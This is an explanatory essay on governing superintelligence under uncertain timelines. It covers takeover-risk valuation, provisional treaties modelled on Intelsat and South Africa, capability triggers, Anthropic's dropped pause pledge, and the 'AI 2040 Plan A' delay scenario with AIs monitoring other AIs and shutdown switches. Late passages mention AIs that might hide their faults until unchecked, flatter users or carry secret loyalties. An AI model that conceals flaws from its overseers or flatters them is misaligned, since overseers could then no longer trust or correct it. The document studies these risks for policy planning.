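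Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, sets out the other side. With more time, people who want to reduce the risk can raise more money, train more researchers and understand the problem better. The note also raises a point it describes as neglected: preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good, and how good it would be may depend on when AI arrives.

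The note compares three scenarios, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without considering how likely each one is. The value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. To estimate the value of that future, two members of the group, Mia and Will, each guessed four probabilities for each scenario and multiplied them together. Each probability assumes that the events covered by the previous ones have gone well.

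| Chance of (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Power going to enough people with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people thinking and bargaining well | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
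| Value of the future, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both of them rated the 2035 future highest. On Mia's figures it is worth 29% more than the 2027 future, and on Will's 54% more. So someone should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least that much more in it, before allowing for how likely the scenarios are. The 2035 future is also worth 93% more than the 2045 one on Mia's figures and 58% more on Will's. (Mia's four numbers for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which would lower her 93% to about 75%.)

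Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by two percentage points in the 2027 scenario but only one point in the 2035 scenario. With Mia's values, the early work is worth 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 and the later work 1 × 0.27 = 0.27. The researcher should then prepare for 2027 unless 2035 is more than about 1.6 times as likely (0.42 / 0.27).

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately are probably in that position. It thinks funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, it tentatively recommends planning for 2045, since humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover if it has longer to prepare.

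The numbers are weak evidence for any of this. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values and bargaining, where Mia calls her figures "illegible guesses". Before doing the exercise, the authors expected later dates to be better still. They changed their minds mainly because they thought China would be more likely to dominate a later transition, and that this would make extreme concentration of power more likely. They admit that they could have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model, or with the same model on a different day.

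The note is also about what a fairly small community of researchers and donors can add, whereas a government already has money and staff and usually lacks political attention. The most useful lesson for a government from the debate is that an early date may deserve more than its share of the effort, but how much more depends on the kind of work. Emergency plans for a lost AI system deserve a lot of extra effort, but a new university department doesn't.

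### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies each outcome's value by its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Car insurers can count past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but nobody has comparable data or a precise model for AI. Estimates of its risks are personal judgements, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more.

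Planners call this situation deep uncertainty, and the simplest of their rules for it is to do what helps whatever the date. Narayanan and Kapoor list many such policies, including whistleblower protections, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* uses the term "no regret" investments for measures that would benefit societies even if a new risk never appeared. RAND's researchers also found that governments need to develop the tools for a crisis long before it starts.

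Another rule is to keep options open by preferring steps that a later government could reverse or expand. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this rule to US national security in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to reach AGI first or to slow its development. They aim to avoid a disaster along the way, whatever course AI takes, and to leave future leaders with as many choices as possible.

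Planners can also test how a policy would perform in many different futures. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites OECD scenarios in which AI progress up to 2030 ranges from a plateau to an acceleration. The OECD thinks current evidence can't rule out any of them. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes using software to generate thousands of scenarios and looking for policies that do well in almost all of them. Government agencies can also rehearse an AI crisis, as in the simulations Girven describes, and find out which of their assumptions fail.

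These rules still depend on probabilities more than they seem to. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine "robust satisficing", which means choosing a policy that does well enough across a wide range of futures. They ask whether it seems sensible only because people are implicitly using probabilities. A planner who tests a treaty against superintelligence in 2030, but not against an alien invasion, has already judged superintelligence to be more likely. They also ask why a planner should settle for "well enough" when another policy might be both robust and better.

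As a rough calculation, suppose a measure helps only if superintelligence arrives by 2030. If the chance of that is 20%, the measure is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent is more than five times its cost. If the chance is 5%, the harm must be more than twenty times the cost. A cheap measure against a disaster easily meets both conditions, so the forecasters' disagreement hardly matters. It matters a lot for a measure that costs a large share of a country's budget.

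### Regulators, a treaty and a welfare system

The three choices below do very differently in a simple stress test.

| Choice | Superintelligence at the end of 2030 | Superintelligence in 2045 | AI stalls near its present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train regulators | Some trained staff are in place before the takeoff | Staff need retraining, perhaps several times | They supervise ordinary AI |
| Draft a treaty | A text is ready if a crisis makes governments willing to sign | Diplomats have to rewrite much of it | Diplomats have wasted some time |
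| Restructure welfare | Payments can start when people lose their jobs | Taxpayers support a system years before most people need it | The country has solved a problem it didn't have |

**Training regulators** is the easiest decision. Regulators would be useful in all three futures, so people who disagree about superintelligence can agree on hiring them. If a government hired 300 specialists at $400,000 each per year, including equipment, it would spend $120 million a year, or $360 million over three years. Suppose they were useful only if superintelligence arrived by 2030. To justify the cost, they would then have to prevent $1.8 billion of harm if the probability of that arrival is 20%, or $7.2 billion if it is 5%. Either amount is small next to the damage that an uncontrolled superintelligence could do.

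What the specialists should learn still depends on the date. Knowledge of today's models would be valuable in 2029 and mostly out of date by 2045, so a good training programme would also teach methods that last longer, such as how to investigate an accident. Companies would try to hire the best specialists, so the government would need to train more than it expected to keep. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators have the resources to act early and to scale up their response as conditions change. An agency of 300 people could, for example, have agreements to borrow another thousand from universities and other departments.

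**Drafting a treaty** is cheap too, and it keeps open the option of adopting one later. Suppose a worldwide treaty takes eight years to set up and talks begin only in January 2033, after a serious accident. Under the invented forecast, the treaty would have a 35% chance of being ready in time. If an existing draft saved two years of negotiation, the chance would rise to 43%.

Signing the treaty is a different decision, because many proposals would limit the number of companies or countries with access to powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits would weaken competition and leave the world dependent on a few systems with the same flaws. If AI stays controllable, they would prefer that many people have it, so that defenders can use it as well as attackers. But they accept that spreading AI widely might make a superintelligence harder to control. No treaty text can be right both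 if AI stays controllable and if it doesn't, so diplomats should draft more than one. They should also check whether each version would still work if China leads the field by the time governments sign, or if training a dangerous model no longer takes a large data centre.

Whether to **restructure a welfare system** depends most on the date, because restructuring costs so much. A country that paid each of its 50 million adults $10,000 a year would spend $500 billion a year, over four thousand times what it would spend on the regulators. Most of that money would be transferred between citizens rather than lost, but taxes would be heavy and the government would have less to spend on everything else.

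*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a paper drafted mostly by language models under human supervision, suggests treating security and welfare differently. Security measures should be planned around the earlier of the plausible dates, because a dangerous capability can do harm as soon as it exists. Governments can adjust economic policy in response to observed job losses and wages, but only if they have already built the means to do so. These include benefits that workers can take from job to job, retraining capacity and room in the budget, all of which need years of legislation and administration.

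That suggests splitting the reform in two. A government could build the payment system now, with a reliable register of citizens and their bank accounts. The register would also be useful in a recession or a pandemic. The payments themselves, which are the expensive part, could wait until there was evidence that people were losing work, and the government could decide then how much to pay.

Waiting does harm here as well. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) introduced the same redistributive tax at later and later dates in a simulated economy. The later the tax began, the more unequal the economy was at the end, and each further delay did more damage than the one before. The paper's magnitudes are only illustrative, so a government can't use them to choose a start date. But the results suggest that a government that waits for overwhelming evidence of inequality may find it much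 harder to reverse.

### What if 2030 passes without a superintelligence?

Under the invented forecast, a government that prepares for 2030 has an 80% chance of reaching the end of that year without a superintelligence. Many voters would then conclude that the forecast had been wrong. Ord says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many newspapers reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. By 2035, the public might dismiss everyone who had warned about AI, just as the danger was becoming real.

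Success could also look like a false alarm. If governments slowed AI development because of the warnings, 2030 would pass quietly, and nobody could prove what would have happened otherwise. Officials can protect themselves a little by never giving a single year. Someone who believed the invented forecast could say that superintelligence has a one in five chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and will probably exist by the end of 2040. Officials could also justify each measure by what it would do even if superintelligence hadn't arrived. For example, a trained regulator could stop a faulty medical AI in 2031.

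Bad rules may last longer than a bad reputation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government tried to restrict encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. The government imposed export controls, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later government decisions eventually undid the restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, so the internet would be less safe for everyone if the restrictions had lasted.

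Hasty AI rules could do similar damage. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't, so strict licensing might protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Rules can also fix categories too early. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk" covers software that reads scanned forms as well as software that rejects claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that people tend to underrate this kind of damage, because nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented. People can cite the possibility of catastrophe to defend almost any precaution, so planners still need to weigh each one against the harm it could do.

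Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments invested in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would be useful however AI develops, but governments have been slow to fund them. The measures also require many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Resilience has limits that matter more if the early forecasters are right. A well-defended hospital would better withstand attacks by criminals using AI, but it might not hold out for long against a superintelligence.

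A less visible loss is the work that nobody starts. If everyone who cares about AI governance works only on emergencies from 2027 to 2030, there will be fewer new researchers, research fields and organisations in 2035. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, took 17 years to pass 10,000 members after Ord co-founded it in 2009. Forethought gives the example of a strong AI safety community in China, which would take a long time to grow and would matter most if China later took the lead. On the invented forecast, a student who begins a five-year doctorate on inspecting AI chips in January 2028 has a 70% chance of finishing before superintelligence arrives.

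## What has to be decided before superintelligence, and what can be provisional?

Governments can't settle everything about superintelligence by 2030, but they may not have to. A superintelligence that shared people's goals could help with many of the problems it created, probably better than today's officials could.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines a stronger version of this idea, in which alignment is the only problem worth working on now. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and no other preparation would matter, while an aligned one could solve people's other problems for them.

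MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. A chemist who looks for new drugs by hand today helps patients only until AI becomes much better at finding them. They would also put off most work on nanotechnology and on technology that changes people's preferences, because they expect both to come late. But they wouldn't put off a problem that will arrive before AI can solve it, or one that will be too late to solve by then.

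### Problems that can't wait

A president or company leader might stage a coup before superintelligence arrives, using AI of only moderate ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of an AI takeover, because AI can more easily help people who already have power than seize power alone. A later superintelligence might be able to work out exactly how to restore democracy, but the people who had abolished democracy would control that superintelligence.

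Some opportunities disappear because an early decision lasts. Governments are now working out rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules could affect how many armed drones countries own when superintelligence arrives. The last major agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make important new space agreements by around 2027.

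Other work takes years however clever the adviser is. A superintelligence could draft a treaty in seconds, but ministers would still have to understand it, argue about it and get it through their parliaments. Replacing the people in charge takes time too. If superintelligence arrives at the end of 2030, the US president will be the one elected in November 2028.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how faster progress would affect human decisions by imagining the last century's events squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

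Agreement is also easier before anyone knows who will win. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, China has a 20% chance, and the winner would control everything. They could agree now to divide control 80:20 whoever wins. On average, each would get the same share as without the deal, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of the whole.

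If the value of a share grows with its square root, for example, China's guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, compared with 0.2 for a 20% chance of winning everything. The American share is worth √0.8 ≈ 0.89, compared with 0.8 for an 80% chance of winning everything, so both countries gain from the deal. But once the United States had won, keeping its promise would reduce the value of its outcome from 1 to 0.89. The deal also becomes less attractive to the leader as it grows more confident of winning. With an 80% chance of winning, the United States gains about 12% by agreeing to share. With a 95% chance and a 95% share, it gains less than 3%.

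A winner that could safely break its promise might do so, so the other countries would need some physical control over the AI. MacAskill suggests two forms of control in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). If the technology allows it, the founding countries would each keep part of an encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two-thirds of them agreed. Each founding country's leader would also have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres.

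### The order of decisions

The table applies these ideas to five decisions. The deadlines are a judgement, because MacAskill and Moorhouse sort problems only into broad groups.

| Decision | Settle it before | What can stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may command the most capable AI, and who may stop it | AI can do most AI research | The permanent form of the body that oversees it |
| A minimum share of power and wealth for those who don't win | One country or company is clearly going to win | Exact taxes, payments and voting rules |
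| When officials may rely on AI for major decisions | They face such a decision | Which decisions, if any, AI later makes alone |
| Basic protection for AI that might have feelings | Businesses depend on owning it in huge numbers | Property, votes and full legal status |
| Limits on claims in space | Anyone can launch a settlement that expands by itself | How to divide what is out there |

**Control of AI projects** comes first because a coup could happen before superintelligence exists. Governments and companies need to decide who can give orders to the best systems, how many people must approve a dangerous order, and what an AI should do if its owner asks it to help seize power. Companies already write documents that set out how their AI should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse think early work on these documents could shape the character of superintelligent advisers, for example by making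 them refuse to help a politician who wants advice only for selfish ends.

**Power and wealth** are easier to divide as shares than as amounts, since nobody knows what superintelligence will be worth. MacAskill's proposed project would reserve 10% of its equity for countries that agree not to train their own frontier models. Half would be split equally among these countries and half in proportion to population. A government could similarly promise its citizens a share and decide the size of the payments later.

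**Digital minds**, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own, are a harder case because nobody knows how to tell whether a system has any. Wrongly denying them protection or wrongly granting them rights could be hard to undo. If companies came to own billions of such systems, they would fight any law that protected them. Someone could win an election by making copies of the systems if a law gave them votes. A provisional rule could forbid gratuitous cruelty, require companies to store old models instead of deleting them, and postpone political rights until a review, so that a later generation could correct either mistake.

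**Claims in space** are the most suitable to defer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems without wide approval, or at least not for a while. People could then ask superintelligence how to govern space before anyone had claimed it. But the agreement has to come first, because a probe would be hard to recall after it left.

### Would anyone follow the advice?

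Leaving a question to superintelligence works only if the AI is aligned, the people who control it ask the question, and they act on the answer. If each condition had an 80% chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance of meeting all three would be about 51%. Decisions made earlier also depend on alignment, since a hostile superintelligence would ignore a treaty as easily as a request for advice. But even with an aligned AI, there would be a 36% chance that the people who control it don't ask or don't act on the answer.

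MacAskill and Moorhouse take seriously the risk that governments won't make good use of a superintelligence's advice. Officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, but they often choose advisers who are loyal or share their ideology. They might distrust a superintelligence, dislike what it told them, or be unable to use it because of procurement and data privacy rules. An AI could also learn to flatter its users, as some human advisers do. Governments can work on some of these problems now by changing the rules and letting officials get used to AI whose advice they can check.

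"Aligned" is also ambiguous. An AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with the dictator, so asking it to share power would achieve nothing. People also can't let an AI decide whether they should trust it, so the people who hand some powers of government to AIs in *Plan A* would have to judge for themselves whether the AIs were ready.

### Rules meant to be replaced

The opposite mistake is to make permanent rules for a technology that nobody yet understands. A provisional institution reduces this risk because it starts work soon but must be reviewed or replaced by a fixed date.

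A government could, for example, pass a law in 2027 that creates an AI agency. A sunset clause would end the agency's powers in 2030 unless parliament renewed them, and a review clause would require a public report on its work in 2029. The law could also contain standby powers, which the agency could use only after a trigger, an observable event that lawmakers had agreed on in advance. If independent testers found that an AI system could do most of a company's research, the agency might gain the power to halt that company's training runs.

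Technical numbers belong in an annex that experts can change without a new law. New York's threshold of 10^26 training operations, for example, could soon be out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2027 will take about 1.2 × 10^24 four years later, or 1/81 as many. A law that kept the old number would miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

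*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have a technical body propose changes to definitions and safeguards as needed. Making these rules easy to change also makes them easy to weaken, since raising a single threshold could exempt every company. The technical body could be allowed to tighten a limit immediately but need a vote of the treaty's members to loosen it.

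### Intelsat: a quick deal that ran late

The satellite organisation Intelsat started with provisional rules. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Congress passed a law in August 1962 creating COMSAT, a company that would build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. American officials hadn't yet discussed the system with those countries and had hardly considered what an agreement might look like. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements, and Intelsat launched its first satellite the following April.

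The United States was in a hurry because it was losing the space race and wanted a success. It kept the talks small by leaving out the UN and the developing countries, and the Europeans negotiated as a bloc. The governments also postponed deciding how much control the United States should have in the long run. It got about 60% of the votes for the time being, and in return it promised to renegotiate later, by which time everyone expected European technology to be stronger.

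Smaller members had some protection, because for fourteen kinds of important decision the United States needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. The treaty, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), also had a rule for deadlock. If members failed to agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the United States needed only another 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it for good. An AI agency could adopt a similar rule for urgent decisions, though it would need a much shorter wait during a takeoff.

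Under the treaty, Intelsat's committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and the parties were to aim for permanent rules by 1 January 1970. The committee reported on time, and the conference opened in February 1969. But negotiators didn't agree on a text until May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years late. The interim rules stayed in force throughout, which suited the United States because it had wanted to keep them for as long as its technological lead lasted.

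The permanent rules reduced American power by capping the US voting share at 40% and, after a transition, ending COMSAT's role as manager. Forethought therefore regards Intelsat as evidence that a leading country can accept less influence later in exchange for temporary dominance.

A leader in AI might have less reason to keep such a bargain. Europe became a stronger negotiating partner as its technology improved, whereas a country with superintelligence might pull further ahead every year. The United States also got its way on the early decision it cared about most, the type of satellite. In AI, the early decisions could settle nearly everything. But American AI companies rely on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, which gives other countries leverage they didn't have over satellites.

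MacAskill's draft treaty copies Intelsat's two stages, with interim rules followed by permanent ones. Its members would have to agree on the permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI arrived in 2029 and superintelligence in 2030, the interim rules could remain in force for four years after superintelligence, when they would matter most. MacAskill says his specifics are almost certainly wrong. For a 2030 arrival, it would be safer to set the deadline before the takeoff and to write interim rules that would be acceptable if members missed it.

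### South Africa: a deadline with consequences

In 1993 South Africa's negotiators had to end white minority rule without first agreeing on everything that would follow. Their interim constitution, the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, Act 200 of 1993*, gave the parliament elected in 1994 two years to adopt a final one by a two-thirds majority. The final text had to comply with 34 principles that the parties had agreed on beforehand, and it could take effect only if the Constitutional Court certified that it complied. Nobody could amend the principles or remove the need for certification.

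The interim constitution also set out what to do if parliament couldn't agree. A panel of experts would have 30 days to suggest changes. If that failed, a simple majority could put a draft to a referendum, where it would need 60% of the vote. If voters rejected it, or the two years ran out, the president had to dissolve parliament and hold an election. According to South African History Online, these steps were meant to deter parties from unreasonably withholding their support.

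The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Constitutional democracy 1994 onwards* reports that the parties still disagreed on the death penalty, property, language and several other matters with little more than two weeks left before the deadline. They adopted a text on 8 May 1996, the last possible day, but the court refused to certify it in September. The Los Angeles Times' *High Court Delays S. African Constitution* reports that nine clauses broke the agreed principles, and that the judges objected most to giving the provinces weaker powers than the parties had promised in 1993. Parliament corrected the text in October, and the court certified it in December.

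Parliament also had to change the process, because the interim constitution had no procedure for a text that the court rejected. The South African government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Third Amendment Act* (1996) added one in April, giving parliament three months to correct such a text. Parliament needed the procedure within five months. An AI charter will have similar gaps, so its members should be able to amend its procedures quickly, with a few principles permanently fixed.

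Intelsat's permanent rules took effect three years late, while South Africa adopted its constitution on the day it was due. One likely reason is that if negotiations had failed, Intelsat's members would have kept interim rules that the strongest member liked, while South Africa's politicians would have had to fight another election. South Africa was also a single country with a court that all the main parties obeyed, and no court has that authority over both the United States and China.

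An AI treaty could still specify what happens if talks to replace its interim rules fail. If its limits on training expired in 2030, a government that disliked them would only have to wait. If all the interim rules continued, a government to which they gave extra votes would have no reason to negotiate. The treaty could keep the limits but cancel the extra votes, so that both governments would lose something by stalling. Either might leave the treaty if the penalty were too harsh.

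Small countries should be careful about what they accept as an interim guarantee. South Africa's interim constitution entitled any party with at least 20 of the National Assembly's 400 seats to cabinet posts, and any party with at least 80 to name a deputy president. The final constitution didn't make this right permanent. After parliament adopted the text, the National Party, which had ruled under apartheid, announced that it would leave the unity government, according to the Peace Accords Matrix. The provinces did better, because the constitutional principles protected their powers and the Constitutional Court enforced those principles.

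### How provisional rules go wrong

Temporary rules can become permanent because renewing them is easier than replacing them. Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks and set an end date for 16 of its surveillance provisions. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Some interim rules work well enough to keep, but if renewal takes only a quick vote, nobody has to look for something better. A law could require a larger majority for each renewal, or forbid renewal until independent reviewers have published their findings.

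Emergency powers are more dangerous, because the people who hold them may be able to remove the deadline. In 1933 the German parliament allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament's approval for four years. When this power was due to expire, Hitler controlled the parliament that decided whether to renew it.

An emergency power over AI could fail in the same way, but faster. If a president took over a company's superintelligence for 90 days, the president might use it to keep control indefinitely. The law should therefore treat stopping an AI and using it as separate powers. Officials could be allowed to shut down a training run quickly, because a company can restart one later, but any order to use the AI would need the agreement of people whom the president can't dismiss. South Africa's final constitution offers a model for limiting how long emergency powers last. A state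 of emergency there lapses after 21 days unless parliament extends it. Each extension can last at most three months, and every extension after the first needs 60% of the votes.

A trigger may also go off too late. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months, and testers examine a company every three months and need another month to report, the ability could be twice the agreed limit before anyone acts. If it doubled every month during a takeoff, it could be 16 times the limit. Officials could allow for this by setting the limit 16 times lower, but at the slower pace the trigger would then go off 16 months early.

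False alarms are also a problem. Suppose testers examine 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, with a test that is wrong 10% of the time. The test will correctly flag 45 dangerous models and wrongly flag 95 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms will be false. If every alarm stopped a company for a year, companies would soon demand an end to the tests. A better first response would be to pause for a few weeks while a separate team repeats the test. If the two teams' errors are independent, about 81% of the models that fail both tests will be dangerous, but 19% of the dangerous models will be missed, up from 10% with a single test.

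Some tests stop being useful as AI systems improve. METR's can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a law with a trigger at 100 hours would depend on a test that doesn't yet exist.

A well-designed trigger is of little use if a company can delete it. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's original safety policy, which set levels of AI capability and the protections each level required, with a commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic removed this pledge in February 2026. Its new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside reviewers, and has an appendix on commitments that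 relate to competitors.

Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, from Firstpost, reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. The newsletter writer Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

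Anthropic had a point, since competitors soon catch up with a company that pauses. It also postponed a training run later in 2026, when no trigger required it to. But the company could have predicted the problem of competition when it made its pledge, and other people can't plan around a promise that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep. A trigger would be more reliable if it applied to all the leading companies and an outside body decided when it had been met. Lawmakers could still change the trigger, as the EU did when it postponed its duties for high-risk AI, but they would have to vote on the change in public.

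### Should plans come before the crisis?

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects the most dangerous period to come after human-level AI is widely used but before superintelligence arrives. Workers will be losing their jobs, and countries without access to the best AI may feel cornered. Politicians who ignored AI will suddenly be willing to consider drastic measures, including some disastrous ones. So many events will seem to demand a response that governments may struggle to tell which ones matter.

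He advises against writing detailed policies for superintelligence now. Nobody knows enough about the technology or about the governments that will have to deal with it, and he thinks most past proposals have proved useless and some have misled the public. He would rather prepare the political system by helping governments understand AI, working with unions and parties on job losses, and spreading access to AI so that fewer countries feel threatened.

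MacAskill also expects sudden political change, but he concludes that someone should work out a good design for an international AI project beforehand, because leaders may one day rush to set one up. Intelsat's founders managed without a plan, but even their interim agreement took two years.

The disagreement depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts. Leicht assumes that the period between human-level AI and superintelligence will probably last years, and he says his argument doesn't apply to a rapid intelligence explosion. If he is right about the timing, governments could wait for better information and still have time to draft a treaty, but in a one-year takeoff they would have to use whatever plans they had already drafted.

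Politicians have also started earlier than Leicht expected. He thought that policy on superintelligence would become viable only after companies had widely deployed human-level AI. The White House accord on "super intelligence" and the dialogue with China both came before this, by most definitions of human-level AI. Both are weak, so he could still be right about stronger measures.

Much of Leicht's criticism is of proposals that people promoted too soon. Diplomats could avoid this by drafting several versions of a treaty without yet asking any politician to support one. But frightened politicians might adopt a draft just because it was ready, even if it was written for a different situation. Every version should therefore have an early expiry date, in case its signatories don't have time to read it properly.

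## Could governments delay superintelligence to gain time?

An institution that won't be ready by 2030 could still be useful if superintelligence came later. The AI companies' own pauses in 2026 gained a few months at most. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes how the US and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence by ten years, from a default date of 2030 to 2040. According to Lawfare, *Plan A* uses a method called "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work in practice.

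### The timetable

| When | What happens in *Plan A* |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI improves much as it does now, without fully automating coding, and becomes the main issue in the 2028 US election |
| 2029 | The new president makes a deal with China, and AI development stops for about six months while the two countries set up ways to check on each other |
| 2030 | The checks are working and the agreed limits begin |
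| Early 2030s | Both governments raise the limit on AI's abilities together, a little at a time |
| Mid-2030s | AI reaches the level of top human experts, and governments stop it there |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
| 2040 | People hand some powers of government to AIs they trust, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards |

Most of these dates come from Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours and Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten. (Kokotajlo at one point puts the halt at expert level in the late 2030s.)

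The economy still grows quickly in this scenario, by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. Governments then limit growth to one doubling a year because they fear upheaval. They ration chips and robots through tradable permits and share the income among their citizens. Alexander estimates the payment at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. These estimates depend on the population of AI and robot workers doubling once or twice a year, and would be much too high if robots took longer to build.

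### How the deal would work

The plan has four principles: buy time, open AI research to public view, spread AI widely, and make the progress reversible.

To gain time, governments would forbid companies to let AI improve itself as fast as it can. AI would keep improving, but at roughly the pace of the last couple of decades. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a world regulator. Over a year or two, the other countries with large AI programmes or a role in making chips would join. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, like the Allied staffs in the Second World War, rather than two leaders only signing a treaty.

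Under open research, companies would publish almost everything they do in the data centres where they train frontier models, including the values they try to give their AI. Conversations with customers would stay private. Kokotajlo prefers this to ordinary inspections because a company that sees an auditor once a month can do as it likes for the rest of the month. An auditor might also mistake dangerous work for harmless research. A rival company reading the same records would be more likely to spot the danger and would have a motive to complain.

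If nobody can race ahead and everyone can read the leader's methods, companies in other countries should catch up. AI would then spread widely without much further effort, and no company or president would have far better AI than everyone else.

Reversibility is a precaution in case the deal collapses. Countries would build many data centres during the deal, which would make a new race faster than the old one. Each side would therefore be able to destroy the other's new data centres, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had at the start. Kokotajlo suggests giving each country a switch that disables the other's new chips. He also suggests putting new data centres in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where destroying them would be less likely to start a world war.

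Publishing all research is the most disputed part of the plan, even among its authors. Kokotajlo pushed for it, while some of the others thought more normal auditing would probably be enough. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* calls it the "beating heart" of the plan, but Kokotajlo thinks it is probably the part least likely to happen.

On the Alignment Forum page for *AI 2040 Plan A*, one reader objected that governments could never undo a mistaken decision to publish research, because everybody would already have it. Another worried that people would use newly published methods to make freely available models dangerous. Kokotajlo answers, in effect, that secrecy is worse, because it lets companies hide unsafe work and give their AIs secret loyalties. He may be right, but the first objection still counts against the plan's own fourth principle, because a government can't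 destroy a published algorithm as it can a data centre.

### What people would do with the decade

The extra time is mainly for alignment research. Kokotajlo finds it absurd to expect a solution in three months. An AI that understood its situation could hide its faults until it no longer needed to, and researchers might have to start again several times with a different design. Safe designs may also be less efficient. If one needs ten times as much computing power, a company in a race can't use it without falling behind. In *Plan A*, the company can wait a year or two until it has ten times as many chips.

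In the plan, companies keep expert-level AIs in secure data centres and have other companies' AIs watch them. Researchers adjust the training until the AIs are honest in every situation anyone can test. This wouldn't prove the AIs would stay honest in new situations, but people could then trust them with research. Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could solve alignment in ten years. He thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might solve it in a few years. If the AIs failed, the plan would let the pause continue indefinitely.

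Regulators would spend these years learning their job on AI that human experts can still understand. A company that wanted to train a new model would have to argue in public that it was safe, and its competitors could argue the opposite. Kokotajlo compares this to a court with a lawyer on each side. Voters and ministers would also have time to get used to AI forecasters and check whether their advice was good, which they couldn't do in a one-year takeoff.

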